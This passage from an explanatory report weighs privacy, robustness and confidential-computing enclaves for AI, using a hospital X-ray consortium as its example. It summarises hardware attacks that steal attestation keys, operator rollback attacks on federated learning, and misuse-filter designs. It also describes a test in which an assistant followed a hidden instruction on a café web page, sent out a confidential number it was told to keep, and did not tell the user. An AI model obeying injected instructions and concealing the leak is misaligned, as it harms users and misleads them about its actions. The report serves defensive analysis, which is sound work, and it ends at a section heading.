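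Asad and Grunseid measured real training on eight Blackwell GPUs, whose links have built-in encryption. Each training step took 11 to 13% longer in two of their tests and 24% longer in a third, which used less precise numbers to speed up the calculations. Encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by about 11 to 18%. These figures are the better guide to current hardware, although they cover only one server. Training across several servers would also require sending encrypted data between them, which neither study measured.

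The hospital consortium's image model is much smaller. Guo and colleagues used federated learning to train a simple model on CIFAR-10 photographs. Running the server and the participants in CPU enclaves reduced throughput by about 5%. They describe this as an early result that needs testing on larger workloads.

### Leaks through side channels

A side channel is an indirect clue to what a program is doing, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory access. An attacker who controls the server's software can observe many of these clues without opening the machine. NVIDIA turns off precise timers and performance tracing in confidential mode for this reason. But according to Lee and colleagues, side-channel attacks are outside NVIDIA's threat model.

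Foreshadow, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2018, used a flaw in how Intel processors run instructions ahead of time. An attacker only needed to run software on the machine to read the contents of SGX enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations. Intel released updates and changed later chips.

CipherLeaks, published in 2021, targeted AMD's protected virtual machines. An attacker who controlled the software that manages these machines couldn't decrypt their memory but could see when the encrypted contents changed or repeated, and the researchers recovered secret keys from these patterns. AMD issued an update, and its newer processors can hide the encrypted contents from the managing software.

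In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that also affects AMD's protected virtual machines. The attacker interferes with the processor instead of observing it, so StackWarp isn't strictly a side channel. An attacker who controls the host could change how a program runs inside the enclave and obtain secrets such as cryptographic keys. AMD released updates for this flaw too.

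Makers can often fix such flaws, but a fix protects the doctor only if the server has installed it. An attestation can include a security version number, which lets the doctor's computer refuse a server without the fix.

Guo and colleagues write that an enclave's integrity protection, which stops outsiders from altering a program or its data, holds even under side-channel attacks. This is true when an attack only reveals a patient's letter, but an attack like Foreshadow reveals the attestation key, which the attacker can then use to vouch for an altered program.

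### Physical attacks on memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exploit the connection between a server's processor and its memory chips. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. A group led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, then developed TEE.fail with the company Synkhronix. In the table, DDR4 is an older type of server memory and DDR5 is a newer one.

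| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Installing a device costing about $50 beside DDR4 memory | Contents of SGX enclaves, and a way to alter SEV-SNP machines that still pass attestation | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |
| WireTap | Attaching a probe costing under $1,000 to DDR4 memory | An SGX attestation key | Intel: outside its threat model |
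| TEE.fail | Attaching a probe costing under $1,000 to DDR5 memory, plus control of the host's software | Secrets from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, including Intel attestation keys | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

All three depend on a compromise in how these chips encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same result, and the processor can't reliably detect whether someone has put back an older copy. Intel's first version of SGX checked for old copies, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. Large AI models need hundreds of gigabytes, and stronger checks would take extra space and time.

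An earlier attack, BadRAM, tampered with the data that records the memory's size. AMD responded in 2024 with an update that checks the memory when the server starts. Battering RAM gets past this check because its device works normally during startup and interferes only later. AMD also offers an option that hides encrypted contents from the host's software, but TEE.fail avoids it by using a probe to read them directly from the wires.

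The stolen attestation keys are the most serious result, because they undermine the checks on other machines. With a key from one server, an attacker could trick the doctor's computer into sending the letter to a machine with no protection. TEE.fail showed that an attacker with a forged CPU attestation could run unprotected AI workloads that appear confidential, without breaking NVIDIA's GPU itself.

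The makers' replies matter because an enclave is supposed to protect a user from the operator, who has the easiest physical access to the server. Asad and Grunseid describe confidential computing as a defence against people with physical access, which overstates the protection, given these attacks. Confidential computing does make an attack harder for a dishonest employee, who would have to get into the data centre, install a device and avoid notice. It offers much less assurance against a company that attacks its own customers, whether by choice or because a government compels it to.

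A service can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from chips that it knows are in a guarded data centre. An attacker then couldn't use a key stolen from a server elsewhere to deceive the service. Someone other than the data centre's operator would have to keep a trustworthy record of where each chip is. Even then, the operator could still open one of its own servers.

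## When hardware protection alone is enough

An enclave can replace software protection completely when the only threat is that whoever runs the machine will read the data. In practice, this requires five conditions:

1. The user wants to keep the data only from whoever runs the machine.
2. The results go only to people entitled to the data behind them.
3. Someone the user trusts can inspect the attested program.
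4. Nobody can do harm through inputs that the program is meant to accept.
5. A physical attack on the server is unlikely, or the user accepts the risk.

A hospital that sends its own scan to a fixed model can meet all five conditions. Joint training and misuse filtering usually fail at least one, so hardware replaces only part of the software protection there.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

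An enclave separates a program from the machine's operator but doesn't separate the program's users from one another. If a service shares a cache of recent prompts between customers, the timing attack described earlier also works in an enclave. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues prevented this attack in their own confidential service by keeping each user's stored work separate (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026).

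If results go to people who are not allowed to see the data, the enclave protects the data only until the program releases those results. For example, strangers can run membership inference on a published model, and an assistant's web search can reveal what the doctor asked.

Attestation is little help if nobody outside the company can inspect the program. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open system for running language models in enclaves, Google's Private AI Compute is hard to verify because its code is closed and outsiders have no compiled program to examine. Inspection matters because, as Shiina and colleagues point out, an enclave doesn't by itself stop a program from sending data over the network or writing it to disk.

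An enclave also runs the approved program on any input that arrives through the proper channel, including an altered X-ray, a poisoned update or a web page with hidden instructions.

Physical attacks can expose both the data and the keys that sign attestations. A hospital might accept this risk for routine scans in a guarded data centre, but it should be less willing if the operator has a strong reason to attack. If the hospital can tolerate the delay, it can instead encrypt the data under its own key or split the computation between two companies.

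### Sending a scan to a fixed model

Suppose a hospital sends a chest X-ray to a pneumonia classifier that another company runs in an enclave. Only the hospital can decrypt the answer, and it already has the X-ray. The image comes straight from the hospital's own scanner, so no outsider has had a chance to alter it. The hospital's auditors have read the code that runs in the enclave, and the hospital accepts the risk of a physical attack.

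The enclave can then replace homomorphic encryption or secure multi-party computation, which would also hide the scan from the company but take far longer. It can also replace the noise that the hospital would otherwise add to the scan for privacy, so the model can use the exact image. With differential privacy at a small ε, that noise would have to make any two patients' X-rays look nearly alike to the company, which would hide the pneumonia too.

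The model is fixed, which matters because a model that learned from each X-ray could reveal something about earlier patients in later answers to other hospitals. The program also keeps nothing from one scan to the next, so an operator who reruns it on the same encrypted scan gets only another encrypted answer. The operator stores the encrypted model file and could restore an older version, so the attested program should check the file's fingerprint before using it.

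The classifier is as easy to fool as it was outside the enclave. If malware on a hospital workstation changes some pixels in an image before encryption, the model can still label a pneumonia case as normal. A developer who wants certified robustness still needs to add noise, for example by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image, though the program can now do this inside the enclave.

The enclave also doesn't protect the children whose X-rays trained the model from membership inference by authorized users. It may make these attacks harder to notice, because the model's owner can count the queries but can't see that someone is probing the model with nearly identical scans. The owner still needs to train with DP-SGD to give the patients a privacy guarantee.

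### Adding noise once in joint training

In federated learning, an enclave can act as the trusted server that the hospitals lack. Each hospital encrypts its update for the enclave. The program inside decrypts the updates, compares them, combines them with a robust rule and adds noise to the result, without revealing any individual update to the operator.

The gain in accuracy is easiest to see with an average. Suppose 1,000 participants each hold a number between 0 and 1 and want to publish the average, with ε = 1 for each participant. Replacing one person's number changes both that number and the sum of all 1,000 by at most 1. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 is enough to hide the change in either case.

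If each participant adds this noise before sending the number, the 1,000 random draws partly cancel, and the noise in the average has a spread of

1.41 · √1000 / 1000 ≈ 0.045

If the enclave adds the noise once, to the sum, the spread is

1.41 / 1000 ≈ 0.0014

The enclave's noise is smaller by a factor of √1000, or about 32. If the true average is 0.10, the typical error is almost half that value when participants add their own noise and about 1.4% of it when the enclave adds the noise. Without the enclave, the same accuracy would take a million participants. The gain grows with the square root of the number of participants, so it is a factor of four for 16 hospitals and only two for four hospitals.

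Secure aggregation can achieve about the same accuracy, but unlike an enclave, it hides the individual updates from the robust rule.

The rule affects how much noise the result needs. Suppose the enclave drops the 100 highest and 100 lowest numbers and averages the other 800. Replacing one participant's number still changes the total of those 800 by at most 1, so the noise in the average has a spread of 1.41/800 ≈ 0.0018. That is 25% more than for the plain average, a modest increase in exchange for resisting extreme values. A median keeps only the middle one or two numbers, so by the same calculation it would need enough noise to obscure the answer.

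The enclave also removes the advantage participants gain by skipping their own noise. Its program limits every number to the range from 0 to 1 and adds the noise itself, so ten liars among 1,000 can shift the plain average by at most 0.01.

The result still needs noise because the other hospitals and the public can attack the joint model. The enclave must add this noise before each release and track the total ε. Hardware can therefore replace secure aggregation, the slow encrypted versions of robust rules, and the extra noise needed when the server isn't trusted, but the released model still needs differential privacy and the robust rule itself is still necessary.

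### How an operator can misuse an aggregator it can't read

A program in an enclave depends on the operator to deliver its messages and store its files. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious operator can use this to interfere with federated learning, either by blocking some participants' messages or by restarting the program from an older saved state, which is called a rollback.

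Blocking messages lets the operator bias the model. In one simulation, 100 participants trained an image classifier, with 50 chosen in each round, and 30 of the 100 held pictures of trucks. The attacker kept 25 of those 30 out of training, and the model became poor at recognising trucks. An operator can work out whom to block without knowing in advance who holds which pictures. It can leave out a few participants, see how the model changes, roll back and try others. In a hospital consortium, the same method could keep out the hospitals that treat a particular group of patients.

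Rollback can also expose a single hospital's update. Suppose four hospitals propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for a parameter, and the enclave releases their average, 1.1. The operator rolls the program back, blocks the fourth hospital's message and gets an average of 1.0. If G₁ is the average over all k participants and G₂ is the average without one of them, the missing update is

k·G₁ − (k−1)·G₂ = 4 × 1.1 − 3 × 1.0 = 1.4

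One extra run per hospital is enough to recover every update.

Robust rules don't necessarily prevent this. Krum, for example, picks the update closest to the others and returns it unchanged. The operator can find out whose it is by leaving out one participant at a time until the result changes. It can then exclude that participant and repeat the process. Wu and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of runs that grows factorially, but the steps they describe need far fewer. With 50 participants, identifying the first update takes at most 49 runs, the next takes at most 48, and so on, for a total of at most 1,225.

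Noise makes the replay attack harder but doesn't stop it. In the example with 1,000 participants and ε = 1, the difference between two runs gives the missing number with a typical error of 2, too large to be useful for a number between 0 and 1. If the operator repeats the pair of runs 400 times and averages the results, the error falls to 0.1. Each run uses up more of the privacy guarantee, but each rollback erases the program's record of earlier runs, so its count of ε doesn't rise. If the saved state also determines the random numbers, both runs use the same noise, which cancels out in a single pair of runs.

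Wu and colleagues examined five earlier designs that use enclaves for federated learning. OLIVE, ShuffleFL and Papaya are open to both biased selection and replay. They assume an honest-but-curious operator, so they were not designed to prevent either attack. DETA allows for malicious servers and divides the work among several enclaves, but has the same two weaknesses. A Google design resists replay because it records progress in a ledger, a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, but its operator can still block participants.

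Their own system, DIST-FL, uses several servers, each with an enclave, and a shared ledger. One server leads each round:

1. The leader chooses the participants at random inside its enclave and records the choice in the ledger before anyone sees it.
2. The participants send their encrypted updates to the servers.
3. The leader tells the other servers which updates it has received, and they send it any that are missing.
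4. The leader waits until enough servers have confirmed the list, then combines the updates inside the enclave.
5. It records the encrypted result in the ledger before releasing it, so it can't return to an earlier state and release a different one.

DIST-FL can withstand f malicious servers out of 2f + 1. With five servers, it can withstand two, and the leader needs confirmation from three, so at least one of the three is honest. Recording only the combined result, rather than every update, saves a lot of traffic. In tests with up to 3,400 participants on 50 cloud machines in three data centres, DIST-FL matched the performance of a single enclave.

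The design helps only if different people control the servers. If one cloud company runs all five, it can roll them all back together. The hospitals in a consortium could each run one, but three or four servers can withstand only one malicious member. Wu and colleagues also do not address side-channel attacks, and they expect standard robust rules inside the enclave to handle malicious participants easily. That is too optimistic, since an attacker can build up a backdoor through many normal-looking updates.

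### Private Safety Processing

An enclave could restore the misuse filters that stop working when users hide their prompts. A filter inside it could read prompts, replies and a user's earlier conversations, then send the company only an alert. But the company isn't entitled to see the conversations behind that alert, so software still has to limit what the alert can reveal about them.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits alerts in this way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced the system in August for customers whose prompts and replies the company promises not to keep. Filters for these customers previously judged each exchange separately. The new system looks for patterns across related exchanges, such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard or requests that look harmless unless read together.

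The conversations stay on the customer's own systems. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share any conversation, for instance to appeal. Under an exception that already existed, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

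In August, OpenAI described customer-held keys and automated review but didn't mention an enclave, so hardware may not be what hides the conversations. A program has to read them unencrypted at some point, and if it doesn't run in an attested enclave, customers have to trust OpenAI's own controls to keep staff from reading them too. A separate product, Private Inference, does run in isolated hardware, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. It entered a closed test in November, while Private Safety Processing had been available to a small group of companies since September. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, also argued for filters that use confidential computing and attestation, but he listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining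 difficulties.

OpenAI published a white paper on Private Safety Processing on 22 September. According to Shiina and colleagues, the system allows only predefined signals of limited size from each review, but how much many reviews reveal in total remains an open problem. Suppose, for example, that an alert can name one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity. Including "no alert", each review has 33 possible results, or about five bits of information. A filter secretly designed to leak data could therefore send about 60 characters of text over 100 reviews. Even a filter not designed to leak could reveal something, since repeated alerts about illegal drugs from a small clinic might point to a patient or a member of staff.

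Anthropic previously required business customers to let it keep data for 30 days to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its later system for large customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the records used to detect misuse in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that the customer's own staff carry out any human review. A bank can catch a dishonest employee through such review, but it is a weak check on a customer that is itself the attacker.

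Both systems are for organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, so it does not protect a doctor who uses a personal account.

### Recording what leaves the enclave

A useful assistant often has to send information out of its enclave, for example to search the web or to let the provider investigate a fault. In CORDE, a system by Shiina and colleagues, anything derived from a user's data stays inside until the program has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it.

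1. The assistant's program sends this record, called a declaration, to a ledger in a separate enclave.
2. The ledger confirms that it has stored the declaration permanently.
3. Only then does the program send the data. If the ledger can't store the declaration, the program sends nothing.

The user doesn't have to approve each message, so an assistant can keep working overnight. The provider's program decides what to send, and the user can check those decisions afterwards. To prevent the provider from hiding a declaration, the ledger numbers each user's declarations and signs the latest number. If that number is 57 and declaration 31 is missing, the user's software detects the gap. The software also checks that the assistant writes to the same ledger that the user reads, because the provider could otherwise keep two ledgers.

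A demonstration shows why CORDE's records are useful. A user gave the assistant a confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to anyone, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to put the number into a web address and open it. The assistant did so, then gave the opening hours without mentioning this. The enclave had kept the number from the operator, but the prompt injection caused the assistant to send it to someone else. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could see the address, including the number, in its records.

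The record-keeping raised the average time per task by 0.44%, from 153.7 to 154.3 seconds, on 723 test tasks that required frequent use of outside services. All 13,402 requests that arrived at those services matched a declaration. The assistant completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, but this doesn't affect the comparison much because the assistant made the same requests in both cases.

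CORDE works only if users read their records, and a long list of web searches may discourage them. It also relies on the provider to avoid tricks that leave evidence. For example, the provider could declare encrypted data that only it could decrypt. Shiina and colleagues assume providers won't risk this because users could later ask what the unreadable data were.

If CORDE is combined with a misuse filter and users can inspect every alert about themselves, a would-be poisoner learns which prompts the filter caught and can reword them. A company that uses the service could let its security staff, rather than the employee concerned, read the alerts. For members of the public, the provider could delay access, but this would also weaken their check on the provider.

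### A trusted model as the intermediary

Some tasks need judgement that a simple filter can't provide. For these, a language model in an enclave could process private data from one or more parties and return to each only what they have agreed to share. Suppose two hospitals suspect they are treating the same child for unexplained injuries. Cryptography can compare identity numbers efficiently but is poorly suited to comparing pages of free-text notes. Both hospitals could instead check the attestation of a model they trust, send it their notes and receive only "probably the same child" or "probably not".

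For this to work, the program must delete the notes afterwards and be able to return only the agreed answers. An inspector can check both restrictions in the code, but can't check the model's judgement that way. One hospital could hide instructions in its notes to make the model give a false answer or reveal a fact about the other hospital's patient. With only two permitted answers, each run can leak at most one bit, so the hospitals should also limit the number of runs.

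Shiina and colleagues used a model in this role after the café leak. The user gave the provider a summary of the leak that left out the reference number. The provider then asked a model inside the enclave to read the saved conversation and explain the cause. The model reported that the hidden instruction on the web page had caused the leak, and it left out the number, so the provider learned the cause without seeing the number.

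This was one staged incident, and the investigator was the same language model that had just followed the malicious instruction. It had been told to treat the saved messages as evidence, and it did so this time. A provider that relied on such reports would still need to restrict what they can contain, because a manipulated model can leak more in a longer report.

### Which protection each threat needs

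The table assumes that outsiders can inspect the attested program. It also assumes that the enclave withstands attack, except in the row on physical attacks.

| Threat | Hardware alone, software alone or both | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reads a scan sent to a fixed model | Hardware alone | An enclave; encrypted computation also works but is slower |
| The operator physically attacks the server | Software alone | Encryption under the user's own key, or two servers that don't collude |
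| Someone alters a scan before the model receives it | Software alone | Adversarial training or certified robustness |
| Strangers infer training records from a released model | Software alone if a trusted server trains it; otherwise both | DP-SGD, inside an enclave if nobody may see the data |
| A curious server reads updates from honest hospitals | Hardware alone | An enclave; secure aggregation also works |
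| A malicious hospital poisons the model and the server is trusted | Software alone | Robust aggregation |
| A malicious hospital poisons the model and the server is curious | Both | Robust aggregation inside an enclave |
| The operator blocks updates or repeats the aggregation | Both | Several enclaves under separate control, with a shared ledger |
| A user misuses a model through hidden prompts | Both | A filter inside an enclave, with limits on its alerts |
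| A web page tricks an assistant into sending out a secret | Both if the operator must not see the secret; otherwise software alone | Defences against prompt injection, with a record of everything sent |

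## How to decide which goal comes first

Some conflicts remain even after a developer has used an enclave wherever it can replace a software protection. A hospital consortium that publishes its X-ray model, for example, still needs DP-SGD to protect the children in the training data. It also needs adversarial training if someone might alter a scan. No formula gives the right balance, because the two defences protect different people from different harms. But the consortium can work through the choice in an order that keeps it from giving up more than it has to:

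1. Name the harm on each side and the people who would suffer it.
2. Ask which of the harms someone could undo.
3. Name the attackers who could realistically cause each harm.
4. Check that the chosen pair of defences really conflicts.
5. Measure privacy and robustness on the same model.
6. Set a minimum for one goal, then improve the other as far as possible.
7. Record the choice, the reasons for it and who made it.

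### Harms, attackers and false conflicts

A privacy failure would harm the children whose X-rays trained the model, while a robustness failure would harm children who come to hospital later. Weakening the privacy guarantee therefore puts the first group at greater risk to benefit the second, so the consortium should consult both. The toolkit in *Data protection by design*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests asking the people affected, among others, about such trade-offs.

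Nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis or recall every copy of a published model. A wrong label may be reversible, depending on how the hospital uses the model. A radiologist who also reads every scan may correct the error within minutes, but it may be fatal if the hospital discharges patients based on the model's output alone.

Considering what attackers could realistically do can show that some defences are unnecessary. To use membership inference, an attacker must already have the patient's X-ray, and someone who has a child's X-ray from a pneumonia ward probably knows the diagnosis. The attack matters more if membership reveals something new, as it would if all the training images came from children with HIV. Altering a scan usually requires access to the hospital's computers, and an intruder with that access could often change the written report instead. A compromised hospital that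 poisons the joint model may be a greater danger, because every other hospital uses that model on its patients.

Some apparent conflicts are easy to resolve. Lowering the clipping limit in DP-SGD can make a model harder to fool without weakening ε, and Li and colleagues' change to adversarial training removed most of the extra privacy leakage it causes. When each hospital adds its own noise, the noise does conflict with a trimmed mean, but the hospitals can avoid this problem by using an enclave they trust.

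### Four candidate models

Suppose the consortium has done all this and trains four models on the X-rays of 5,000 children. The figures below are invented. "Members found" is again the share of members identified at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

| Training | Members found | Accuracy on altered X-rays | Accuracy on unaltered X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 5% | 91% |
| Adversarial | 20% | 62% | 85% |
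| DP-SGD | 0.3% | 3% | 83% |
| DP-SGD and adversarial | 0.5% | 41% | 76% |

Measuring everything on the same model matters because the best figures come from different models. A consortium could report 0.3% for privacy by testing the DP-SGD model and 62% for robustness by testing the adversarially trained one, but no model in the table achieves both.

The next table shows which model the consortium would choose under different minimums. One minimum is 79% accuracy on unaltered X-rays, the accuracy two radiologists achieved on one set of images in the PriMIA experiment.

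| Minimum requirement | What to improve next | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of members found | Accuracy on altered X-rays | DP-SGD and adversarial |
| At most 1% of members found, and at least 79% accuracy on unaltered X-rays | Accuracy on altered X-rays | DP-SGD |
| At least 50% accuracy on altered X-rays | Members found | Adversarial |
| At least 90% accuracy on unaltered X-rays | Either | Ordinary |
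| At most 1% of members found, and at least 50% accuracy on altered X-rays | Nothing left to choose | None |

Requiring a model to match the radiologists' accuracy means replacing one that classifies about 41% of altered X-rays correctly with one that classifies about 3% correctly. That may be acceptable if images come straight from the hospital's own scanners, but not if outsiders can submit them.

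When no model meets the minimums, the consortium can collect more X-rays, restrict who may query the model, or decide not to use one. The consortium could also lower a minimum, but then it should explain why the original was wrong.

Averaging the three results would let good accuracy make up for any amount of exposure, which a minimum prevents. If privacy is counted as the share of members the attacker doesn't find, the adversarially trained model would have the highest average, about 76%, even though an attacker could identify 1,000 of the 5,000 children.

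The choice can also depend on differences too small for the test to detect. With 500 test images, a measured accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, so the true accuracy of the model with both defences might meet the 79% minimum. With 2,000 images, the margin would shrink to about 1.9 points, and the consortium could be fairly confident that the model falls short. The privacy test also needs many images, because with only 1,000 non-members, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand depends on a single image.

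The consortium should fix its minimums before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick minimums that favour a model it already likes. A graph of the results helps to rule out any model that another beats on every measure, though it rules out none of these four. The ICO has offered worked examples of how to visualise such trade-offs, according to Covington's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* (2019).

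### What the law fixes in advance

The consortium can't set every minimum as it likes. Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to build data protection into a system from the design stage. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. That includes the integrity, availability and resilience of systems as well as confidentiality, so keeping the X-rays secret isn't enough.

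Both articles let an organisation take account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk to individuals. Neither sets a maximum ε or a minimum accuracy under attack. UK law contains similar duties, and the ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* says the right security measures depend on the risks of each use.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both privacy and robustness. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the wording as of April 2026, before the EU amended the Act in July. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which presumably include membership inference. The article doesn't rank these threats, so a developer can accept somewhat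 less protection against one to improve protection against another, but shouldn't ignore either.

It is still unclear what level counts as appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The technical standards that should help developers comply are also late, as the European Union acknowledges in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

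The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes medical devices in the later group, so the X-ray model would probably belong there. A system on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

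Medical devices may end up with fewer duties under the Act. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt them from all but a few of the Act's provisions. The July amendment also allows the Commission to limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection. A consortium that plans to release its model in 2028 should therefore check the rules again before release, but its duties under the GDPR already apply.

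### Choosing two goals out of three

In the 2025 version of their position paper, Allouah and colleagues argue that designers should prioritize two of the three goals of privacy, robustness and efficiency, and relax the third by a stated amount. They believe that no system can fully achieve all three under worst-case assumptions, where malicious participants may send anything and coordinate perfectly, and nobody can be trusted to see unprotected data.

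Part of this argument is proven, since the lower bound on error shows that privacy noise and malicious participants together limit accuracy. The part about efficiency is less certain because it depends on the best known aggregation rules being slow, and someone may find a faster one. Allouah and colleagues also define efficiency to include computing time, data traffic and the number of records needed for a given accuracy. This definition is so broad that almost any drawback of combining privacy with robustness counts as lost efficiency, which makes the claim hard to disprove.

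They apply the idea to four kinds of system:

| System | Goals put first | Goal relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital consortia | Privacy (ε of about 1 to 3) and efficiency | Robustness |
| Fleets of self-driving vehicles | Robustness and efficiency (updates within 100 milliseconds) | Privacy |
| Phone keyboards | Privacy (ε below 10 per phone) and efficiency (under 40 kilobytes uploaded per round) | Robustness |
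| Language models fine-tuned for one person | Privacy, with partial robustness | Efficiency |

The case for relaxing privacy in vehicles is strong only if they must learn from one another while driving. The argument is that differential privacy would take too much time or reduce accuracy too much, and that secure aggregation would be too slow. A car needs an answer in milliseconds to brake, but training a shared model is less urgent. If the car's update can wait until it is parked, there is time for secure aggregation. Adding noise for differential privacy takes almost no time, though it may still reduce accuracy. Privacy matters for vehicles because their data can reveal where their owners live and work.

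In the keyboard example, two malicious phones among 20,000 were enough to plant a backdoor, which shows how little robustness can be left. Allouah and colleagues cite another study as having repeated the attack on Google's keyboard, but that study's title is about a privacy failure. Relaxing robustness is easier to defend for a keyboard than for a medical model, because users see a suggested word before they accept it. It is less clear that the keyboard puts privacy first, because an ε close to 10 is a very weak guarantee, even when it covers everything a phone contributes. Most of the practical protection may therefore come from secure aggregation.

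In the fine-tuning example, each user uploads private text, and the provider trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for that user alone. Allouah and colleagues consider efficiency the relaxed goal because the provider has to store and recheck millions of adapters. If an adapter takes 10 megabytes, a million of them take 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Rechecking them takes more work and adds seconds to each update, but many services could accept that delay.

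The position paper's evidence of poor robustness fits this example badly. It comes from a study of poisoned training instructions, and the paper gives the number of poisoned examples needed as about 100 in one place and only one in another. A user who poisons a personal adapter mainly damages their own assistant. The greater danger is poison in the underlying shared model or in a document that someone else has sent to the user.

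### Should privacy lead in medicine?

Allouah and colleagues say that robustness must come first in safety-critical applications, such as vehicles, and that privacy may come first in personal applications, such as healthcare. A model that diagnoses pneumonia is both safety-critical and personal.

A hospital consortium has good reasons to put privacy first. Parents may refuse to share their children's scans if they expect a leak, and without scans the consortium has no model to protect. The members are also known institutions that have signed contracts, so they are less likely to attack the model deliberately than anonymous phone users are. But contracts don't stop an outsider from taking over a hospital's computer and poisoning the model.

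Suppose the consortium's hospitals see 10,000 children with pneumonia in a year, and a poisoned model misses an extra 5% of them. If no one reviews the model's results, 500 more children go home untreated. If radiologists also read the scans and catch four out of five of these errors, the number falls to 100. These figures would make it hard to justify relaxing robustness for a model used without review.

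Medicine therefore needs a minimum for both goals, and the consortium should choose what to improve next based on how hospitals use the model. If they use it to help researchers count cases across regions, a few wrong labels do little harm and stronger privacy matters more. If they use it to send children home without a second reader, accuracy on poisoned and altered data should come first once the privacy minimum is met. If the consortium can't reach both minimums, it can keep a radiologist in charge of every diagnosis, which reduces the harm from a wrong label without weakening privacy.

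### How realistic the worst case is

Allouah and colleagues also argue that worst-case assumptions often go beyond practical needs and hide more realistic trade-offs. If this is right, much of the conflict comes from the assumptions. When 20 hospitals trust nobody, the privacy noise adds about 20 times as much squared error as it would with a trusted server. A trusted shuffler, random numbers shared between hospitals, and encrypted updates can each reduce this extra error.

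Each of these solutions relies on an assumption, for example that certain parties won't collude. If the assumption is false, the privacy guarantee can fail without any visible change in the model. An assumption is safer if somebody can check it. Hospitals can verify an enclave's attestation and have an auditor inspect the shuffler, but they can't check that two members will never collude.

The number of attackers to plan for also depends on the system. Twenty hospitals that know one another needn't assume that nine of them are malicious. A keyboard company can less safely assume that attackers are few, because one person can set up many fake phones. Any such number is partly a guess, so the hospitals should test what happens if theirs is wrong. If the model still works with one malicious hospital but fails with two, the hospitals are relying heavily on their guess.

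### Recording the threat model and the results

Allouah and colleagues propose a five-field template for stating what a system is meant to withstand. The table shows their example beside an invented one for a consortium of 20 hospitals.

| Field | Their example | Hospital consortium |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Control up to 5% of participants | Control one hospital's images and updates |
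| Who may collude | All malicious participants | The malicious hospital and the server's operator |
| Whom the system trusts | A server that is honest but curious | An attested enclave, but not its operator |
| Acceptable failure | Accuracy falls by up to 10% under the worst poisoning | Accuracy falls by up to 3 points, and an attacker finds at most 1% of members |
| Conditions of the test | 100 rounds with 10,000 users whose data are alike | 200 rounds with each hospital's own scans |

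Test conditions matter as much as the attacker. A defence that passes a test on 10,000 users with similar data could still fail across hospitals with different scanners and patients.

Allouah and colleagues also want developers to report all three goals together, so that nobody can advertise one result and leave out its cost:

- For privacy, ε and δ, along with the success of membership inference.
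- For robustness, the share of malicious participants the system tolerates, or the attack's success rate under a stated threat model.
- For efficiency, training time, the data each participant sends per round, and the loss of accuracy compared with a model that has no defences.

The sample report describes a language model with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶. It tolerates 1% malicious participants with at most a 10% drop in accuracy. Training takes four hours and 40 kilobytes per participant per round, with an accuracy loss of less than 2%.

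The sample also lists "5% membership inference accuracy", which is hard to interpret because guessing gives 50% if half the candidates are members. The figure may mean the share of members found, but then the report should also give the false-alarm rate. It should also state what counts as one record. For the X-ray model, the consortium should add accuracy on altered images, because tolerance of malicious participants doesn't show how well the model handles them.

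### What regulators want on paper

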